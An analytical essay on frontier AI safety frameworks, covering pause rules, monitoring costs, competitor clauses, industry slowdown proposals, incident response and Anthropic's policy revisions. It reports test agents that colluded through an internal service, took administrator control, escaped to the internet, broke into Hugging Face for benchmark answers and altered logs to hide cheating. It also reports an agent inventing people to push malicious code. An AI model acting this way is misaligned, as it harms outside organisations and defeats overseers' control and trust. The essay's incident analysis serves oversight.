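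The framework did much less to determine what those safeguards were. It left OpenAI to specify them when a model reached the Critical level, so engineers had to design them while research waited. OpenAI let work on Astra continue where it met the new controls, rather than halting all development. This may have complied with the framework's rule on halting, either because doubt about whether Astra had crossed a threshold did not count as crossing it, or because the new controls supplied the missing standard. OpenAI's posts don't explain which reason applied.

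The Critical threshold can't have caused the pause after the breach, because Astra was the first model to receive that rating and was not involved. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can slow part of its research while continuing the rest, but weaker evidence that a written framework will make it do so.

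A framework could reduce the improvisation with a rule for restarting, such as:

> On the day we pause a run or workload, we write down why, which results would let it restart, and who will judge those results. The judge must not work on the project. If we later change the conditions for restarting, we publish the change and our reasons. When the work restarts, we publish the results or give them to an outside reviewer.

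### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it checks, where inference means running a model to produce output. A company with a fixed number of chips that monitored all its inference this way could do only about 83% (100 ÷ 120) of its previous work, losing the equivalent of two months a year. If only half of its inference needed monitoring, it would lose about 9%, or just over a month.

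Permanent monitoring can therefore cost more than a two-week pause, but it is usually the better choice because it protects work all year and lets research continue. The company can also add chips or make the monitors more efficient. OpenAI says the cost varies a lot between workloads, so a framework should require the company to measure it for each workload before deciding that monitoring is too expensive.

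Security engineering can also slow research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new secure environments, but gave no figure. Much of the delay came from rebuilding systems that were already in use. A company that builds secure environments before it needs them could avoid some of this delay.

### The fear of falling behind

A developer that slows down also has to consider its rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They said that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's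 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. If AI companies are in this position, each will race to win the market if its rival slows down, and to avoid losing it if its rival races. A shared promise to slow down will then fail unless somebody can punish companies that break it.

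A company that fears a catastrophe enough might prefer to slow down as long as its rivals do too. It would then need proof that they had slowed, but no threat of punishment. Anthropic took roughly this position in June, when it said in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The verification systems this would need did not yet exist.

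### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows for a rival that develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that risk if it:

- has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
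- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

The argument for the clause is that withholding an ability protects few people if anyone can get it elsewhere. If a rival's public model already found unknown browser flaws for anyone who asked, criminals would use that model, and OpenAI's restrictions would mainly burden the defenders trying to repair the flaws.

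But the argument works only for misuse. If another company trains a dangerous model carelessly, OpenAI's own training run is no less likely to go wrong. The comparison with the rival also sets a low standard. If the rival stops 40% of attempted attacks, OpenAI could stop 45% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether its change meets that condition. A better clause would apply only to misuse and set a minimum level of protection that holds whatever rivals do. OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause in its posts about Astra.

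Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to pause alone, and its current promise to delay development applies only while it is clearly ahead of its competitors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company's reason is that an uncoordinated slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. This concern is serious because, if the most careful company stopped and the others didn't, the public would face much the same models with one fewer careful developer at the frontier.

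But the promise lapses when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Leading companies now release comparable models within weeks of each other, so the promise may rarely apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's presence at the front pushes other companies to go faster. Amodei counters that a leading company can set an example that others copy, but he concedes that a company behind the leaders can also do this to some extent.

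*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on competitors, but Amodei gives no test for when it would apply. If Anthropic keeps its clause about rivals, it should at least state in months how large a lead it means, and let an outside reviewer check whether it has one.

### The call to slow down together

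Anthropic was still saying in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

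Amodei was not proposing to stop training. Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes it difficult.
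3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He also said he had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI system would behave. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

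Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported endorsements from the four biggest laboratories within nine hours. Pachocki had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

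Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A leading company does gain if every company slows down and stays in the same position. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

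Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also called for binding national rules for the handful of laboratories with the most capable models. Lehane wrote that if developers can't meet a safety standard without slowing the growth of capabilities, they should put the standard first.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one sign that it has reached a threshold. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI set neither the first threshold nor the pass mark. Until companies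 agree on both, each can say it supports the plan without changing what it does.

### Waiting before AI improves AI

Microsoft favours graduated limits on autonomous AI research. Amodei's second essay, also published on 30 November, proposes a specific limit, a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

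*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The figures are the middle of a wide range of outcomes and depend on the company applying the wait throughout the coming acceleration.

| Wait before use in AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
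|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. Delaying one run can give a company time to prepare safeguards for that run, but it is a poor way to slow AI progress as a whole.

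Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near a cliff. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude separated today's models from dangerously capable ones, the waits would total 84 days. Lifland is less critical and sees value in practising the method. But 14 days leaves little time for serious checks, since even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks. Investors don't seem to have expected the wait to cost Anthropic much, since Parekh reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

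A fixed wait is easy to verify, but it can end before anyone has learned whether the model is safe. A safety case addresses that question directly, though it depends on disputed judgements. Lifland doubts that safety cases are the right basis for pacing at present and prefers a cap on the computation that companies may use for AI research. A framework could both set a minimum wait and require a safety case at the end of it.

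Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is over how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems.

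### What delay costs

Amodei also argues against moving too slowly. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

This argument depends on how long a slowdown would delay AI's benefits and how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year and a slowdown postpones all of that benefit by two months. About 1.7 million people would die who could have lived. If the slowdown also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive by more than 1 in 4,800, it would on average save more lives than the delay would lose.

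The case for a slowdown depends more on whether it reduces the risk at all than on how many lives AI could save. If less careful developers take the lead, a slowdown could increase the risk, and people could also die because treatments arrive later. A partial measure, such as delaying a developer's next training run, lets medical researchers keep using existing models, so it would probably delay treatments by less than it delays the new model.

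Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasise a different defence, society's resilience, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider it the most neglected protection against AI risks, and expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI's effects arrive. Resilience is especially valuable if a slowdown fails, because repaired software resists an attack no matter which company's model made it possible. But it would protect people less well against a new pathogen, or against a model that can find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

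Cybersecurity is the easiest area in which to slow part of the work without stopping research. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. A framework could extend this period by delaying a model's release and giving the maintainers of critical software access first. The company would then base the release date partly on how many of the serious flaws the maintainers had repaired.

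## Preparing for incidents and learning from them

Safeguards sometimes fail, so a framework needs a procedure for incidents. It should define an incident broadly, as any case where a model acts outside its permitted limits, a safeguard stops working, or someone steals the weights or gets forbidden help from the model. A near miss is a similar event that does no harm, perhaps because a second safeguard held. Near misses deserve attention because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. OpenAI had several near misses in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, and it resumed testing within two days of the most serious one.

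### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on ExploitGym. This benchmark tests whether a model can find a software flaw and build a working attack on it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. The models, working as agents, rarely gave up. They exchanged messages through an internal software service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

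| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service, and took it offline. |
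| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |
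| 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' involvement. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

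Hugging Face found the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident, which is sensible advice for any company that might have to investigate thousands of automated actions.

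OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and concerned later activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover this test. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but ordinary security tools had already raised two alerts, and the first led staff to the right test. Better detection would therefore have helped only if someone had then kept the test stopped.

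### Who gets the alert and who can stop the system

At OpenAI, a top-priority alert now goes to the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. On 27 June, the staff on duty judged whether the activity was serious enough to stop the test. The activity was real, so they couldn't have shown that the alert was false, and the new rule would have made them pause the test two weeks before the break-in.

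But this applies only if the alert has top priority, which requires a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Suspicious traffic inside a research network might rank lower. A framework should therefore give examples for each level, and treat a second alert from the same test as more serious than the first. It could use three levels:

| Level | Example | Who hears, and how fast | Who can stop the system |
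|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A model tries a forbidden connection and the isolation blocks it | The test's owner and the incident officer, within a day | Anyone running the test |
| Incident | A model gains a permission nobody gave it, or two near misses come from one test | Security and safety staff, within 30 minutes | Any of them, without asking permission |
| Serious incident | A model reaches the internet or another organisation's systems without permission | The same staff at once, and the chief executive and the board's safety committee within two hours | The system stops automatically, and people decide only when to restart it |

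Response times have to hold at night and at weekends. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and most of the break-in at Hugging Face also happened at a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

One person also needs to see all the reports. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' messages in May and others handled the alerts in June and July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages meant. A single log with a named owner would make a pattern like this easier to spot. OpenAI is now writing a protocol that specifies which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause, notify others and restart.

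### Keeping evidence and warning others

Rushing to repair a system can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Before rebuilding anything, staff should copy the logs and files to a place the model can't reach, and record the exact model version, its instructions and its tools. They should also write down who made each decision and when.

OpenAI discovered the link with Hugging Face through files it had preserved. Staff had saved the contents of an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in to its own systems. OpenAI also secured the research model's weights instead of deleting them, so investigators may still be able to reproduce the behaviour.

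Copies matter even more when the model may try to change the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents altered some of the logs they could reach to hide their cheating from the test's automatic scorer. The investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not see the agents change the original records.

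The first people to notify are those whose systems may be under attack, because they can still limit the damage. The makers of any flawed software come next, then regulators and the police, and then the public. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link. Anthropic found similar incidents on Friday 24 July and told the affected organisations the following Monday. A framework should require affected organisations to be notified within 24 hours, including at weekends.

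### Finding the cause

After the 5 July discovery, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests. Agents reached the internet by another route the next day. A team that has just found one way out should assume there are others and have its strongest available models attack the repair before restarting the work.

The cause may also lie in the model. OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating or for getting into parts of a system it wasn't meant to use. The latter behaviour became more common during one of the training runs, and repairing the network would not have removed it.

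METR therefore wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would ask whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned fix addressed the cause. Ideally they would be independent and allowed to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

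The investigation by METR and Redwood was a good start. OpenAI did not pay for it, and supplied about 1,300 records of agents' work. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message system and 700 had joined the attack. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked and how good its own investigation was, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They therefore did not cover OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which is probably the most useful decision to study for anyone writing an incident procedure. A framework should promise that outside investigators can examine the company's response as well as the model's behaviour.

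Each finding then needs an owner, a deadline and a test that the fix works. Staff should withdraw every safety case that relied on the failed safeguard until someone has rewritten the case, and add the failure to the company's drills. If the incident fell between two levels of the procedure, or nobody knew who could stop the work, the company should change the framework itself.

### Similar cases

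OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and got into the systems of three organisations. In one case, this included a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents were in April. Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left a connection open.

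Two of the models kept going despite signs that their targets were real. The third and newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this, but three uncontrolled cases can't show that newer models behave better.

Meta then disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular. The firm said it was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

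The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support its request. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July. A general security alert exposed it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

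All four organisations were testing hacking skills, and at least three had switched off some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI and AISI also found that very hard or apparently impossible tasks encouraged models to look for forbidden routes. None of the four stopped the activity before it reached outsiders. Anthropic and AISI both concluded that live monitoring of the tests could have helped. A monitor that only watches doesn't reduce a model's score, so testers can use one without spoiling the results. They should also check before each test that the task has a solution and that the model's internet access matches what the instructions say.

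### Reporting deadlines

The next table compares the deadlines with two possible starting dates: 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, and 5 July, when it found that they had taken control of its own service. The comparison is hypothetical for New York because its act was not yet in force.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Due if counted from 20 July | Due if counted from 5 July |
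|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August | 20 July |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 23 July | 8 July |
| EU Code | After learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 25 July | 10 July |

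OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July met all the reporting deadlines if they are counted from 20 July. Counted from 5 July, the New York and EU deadlines would have passed before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A report at that point might have led someone to question the restart of the tests. But these deadlines run only from when a company recognises what has happened, so a framework should include deadlines that run from the first alert that staff can't dismiss.

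The law may not require a developer to report an incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but the act excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. A California emergency services official told a state hearing in August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

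Other rules could leave the same gap. The EU's disputed exemption for research and testing might cover these cases. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced it, but the bill might not have required OpenAI to report that incident.

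Exempting tests from incident reporting makes sense when a model misbehaves inside a closed simulation, since the test is meant to find such behaviour. The exemption is not justified once the model has entered someone else's systems, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not it happened during a test. Companies should therefore commit in their frameworks to reporting such cases voluntarily.

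### Whether to publish

The events of July are the best argument for publishing. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found intrusions that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Neither of the first two victims it reached had detected them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack so that others in the industry could study it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

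Publishing also exposes a company to legal and commercial harm. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement before it learned who was responsible. Delangue said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* expected questions about liability. Schneier on Security asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law. Customers may also move to a rival that has had the same problem but did not disclose it.

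Secrecy is risky when there is a victim, though. Hugging Face's investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems before the two companies shared their findings, so OpenAI's involvement might well have come out anyway. OpenAI would then have faced an accusation of concealment as well as the same legal questions.

The company can still hold back some details. Instructions for using an unrepaired flaw help attackers, and full records can identify victims, which is why Anthropic at first planned to release only one redacted transcript. A reasonable policy is to publish the dates, the harm, the failed safeguard and the company's mistakes within days, and to publish technical details after the repairs.

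### Sharing near misses

A near miss has no victim to expose it, so a company can easily keep it secret. Commercial aviation had this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline.

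The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues warnings. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Some parts of such a system already exist for AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 used private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. California's law gives developers a confidential channel for submitting their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal website. From January 2027, the state will also publish an anonymised yearly report on critical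 safety incidents. But a yearly report is too slow to warn companies about a weakness that several of them may have today, and the definition of a critical incident leaves out most near misses.

In a system closer to aviation's, a body without enforcement powers would receive reports within ten days, remove the company's name and warn other developers. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a few companies train frontier models and a description of the test might identify the company. The body could often prevent this by describing only the weakness. For example, a warning to check whether its testing firm had left an internet connection open would have been enough to help Meta.

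Legal protection might reward carelessness. To address this, the aviation rules suggest protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. Regulators couldn't use a company's prompt report of a near miss as evidence against it, but they could still act on what they learned from other sources. The protection would not apply if a model had harmed outsiders, or if the company had reported the same weakness before and failed to fix it. Under such a scheme, OpenAI could have reported its 27 June alert by 7 July, and Anthropic might have checked its own tests two weeks earlier.

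## Revising the framework

A framework soon stops fitting the models it covers if it is never revised. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set exact figures for testing, such as using 1% of computation for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before the next threshold. Thirteen months later, the company replaced them with general requirements. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), new research could make such specific methods outdated, and nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence.

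But a company that can change its framework whenever it likes is hardly bound by it. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its next security standard had to stop, and began applying that standard the same month. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and much less from a few employees stealing the weights. That argument is plausible, but a company about to miss its own standard could have made it too. A good revision procedure has to help outsiders tell a justified change from one made to avoid missing a standard.

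### From version 2.2 to version 3.0

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready in time.

A footnote contained an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could loosen its rules if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate.

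Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise. The table draws on a comparison by Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, a research organisation. The last column is a judgement of the commitment's strength, not its merits.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Weaker |
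| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever competitors do | Slightly stronger |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Weaker |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No threshold at this level | Weaker |
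| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | Weaker |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Separate category | Stronger |
| Regular reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months | Stronger |
| Public safety goals | No roadmap | A published roadmap of non-binding goals | Stronger |
| A rival's better safeguard | No duty to match it | A significant effort to match it, if the cost is similar | Stronger |

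Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Its own plans include keeping the existing protections and working towards the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. The company has to discuss in its risk reports how far it falls short of these recommendations.

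Four smaller revisions followed:

- **Version 3.1, 2 April:** Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated AI research and made it clearer that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it.
- **Version 3.2, 29 April:** The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its powers over outside reviews.
- **Version 3.3, 26 May:** Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.
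- **Version 3.4, 8 July:** Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again and changed who may read the full risk reports.

Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December. Anthropic updates the roadmap separately. In October it added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

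### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, began pushing for it in February 2025. He bases his argument on the old policy's effects inside Anthropic, and says it worked well when the goal was difficult but achievable. For example, making models hard to trick into helping with weapons required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts the company would have managed it without a public commitment.

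The next goals would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers, and its leaders thought its models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Anthropic made a similar point when it announced version 3.0, citing a RAND report that called the highest security level "currently not possible".

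An unreachable goal also distorts measurement. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the company would have had to stop. Karnofsky says this put enormous pressure on staff to find that models were below the thresholds and safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgment, but he felt the pressure himself.

Anthropic could still have paused as a warning to the world. Karnofsky expected the warning to fail because the evidence was too ambiguous. In May 2025 the company strengthened its safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist and that its rivals would use the pause to get ahead.

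The argument about measurement is the strongest of these. Outsiders can dispute a candid report that a model is dangerous, but they can do much less with a false report that it is safe. The argument about unreachable goals is also good, but it covers only the higher levels, so it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause for safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments. Anthropic could have promised not to release a model without its existing protections against weapons misuse, which it has shown it can provide.

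### The charge of a broken promise

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word to people who relied on it. In their view, a promise is a commitment only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes difficult. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Another said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise.

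Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to its policy. But he says the policy always allowed for revision, and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. His 2024 paper supports both readings. It described companies delaying development "if needed" to get safeguards ready, but also suggested escape clauses for when less careful rivals were close to building more capable models.

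The critics' strongest point is about how Anthropic presented the promise. The company put the commitment at the front of the document and the exception in a footnote, and in 2023 it had called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic also rewrote the rule without having used the exception. It says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

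Karnofsky prefers changing early to waiting, because invoking an escape clause at the last moment would teach other companies that they can scrap commitments that become inconvenient. Changing early is more honest, and it gave people time to object. But other companies could draw the same lesson from an early change, and anyone who had joined Anthropic because of the promise still lost what they had relied on.

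### GovAI's mixed verdict and what has happened since

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the third, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The escape clause would also have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little to the danger.

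They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will now cause less of a scandal. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They suggest inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

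They think that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others respond. The early evidence on how Anthropic is carrying it out is mixed. METR examined part of the first risk report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The new system was meant to produce this kind of public disagreement, but nothing in the policy required Anthropic to change course in response.

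Anthropic has also met some of its roadmap goals. In October it announced that its automated system for attacking the company's safeguards had done at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the original target as 1 January 2027, almost three months later. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it had published the test in advance.

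On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can hold back without a binding promise. But unless the clause about being clearly ahead of competitors applied, the policy did not require the pause, and Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

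### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's April 2025 revision strengthened some parts of its framework and weakened others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced new reports on safeguards and clearer rules for the framework's two capability levels. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model. OpenAI explained why it dropped persuasion and named the product rules that would cover it instead. Anthropic handled nuclear weapons less well, removing them from version 3.0 of its framework without explanation.

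But OpenAI presented all the changes as improvements, even though they removed a protection against political manipulation that better reports on biological safeguards did not replace. A company should classify each change separately, because an overall label such as "stronger" lets it hide one that weakens the framework among several that improve it.

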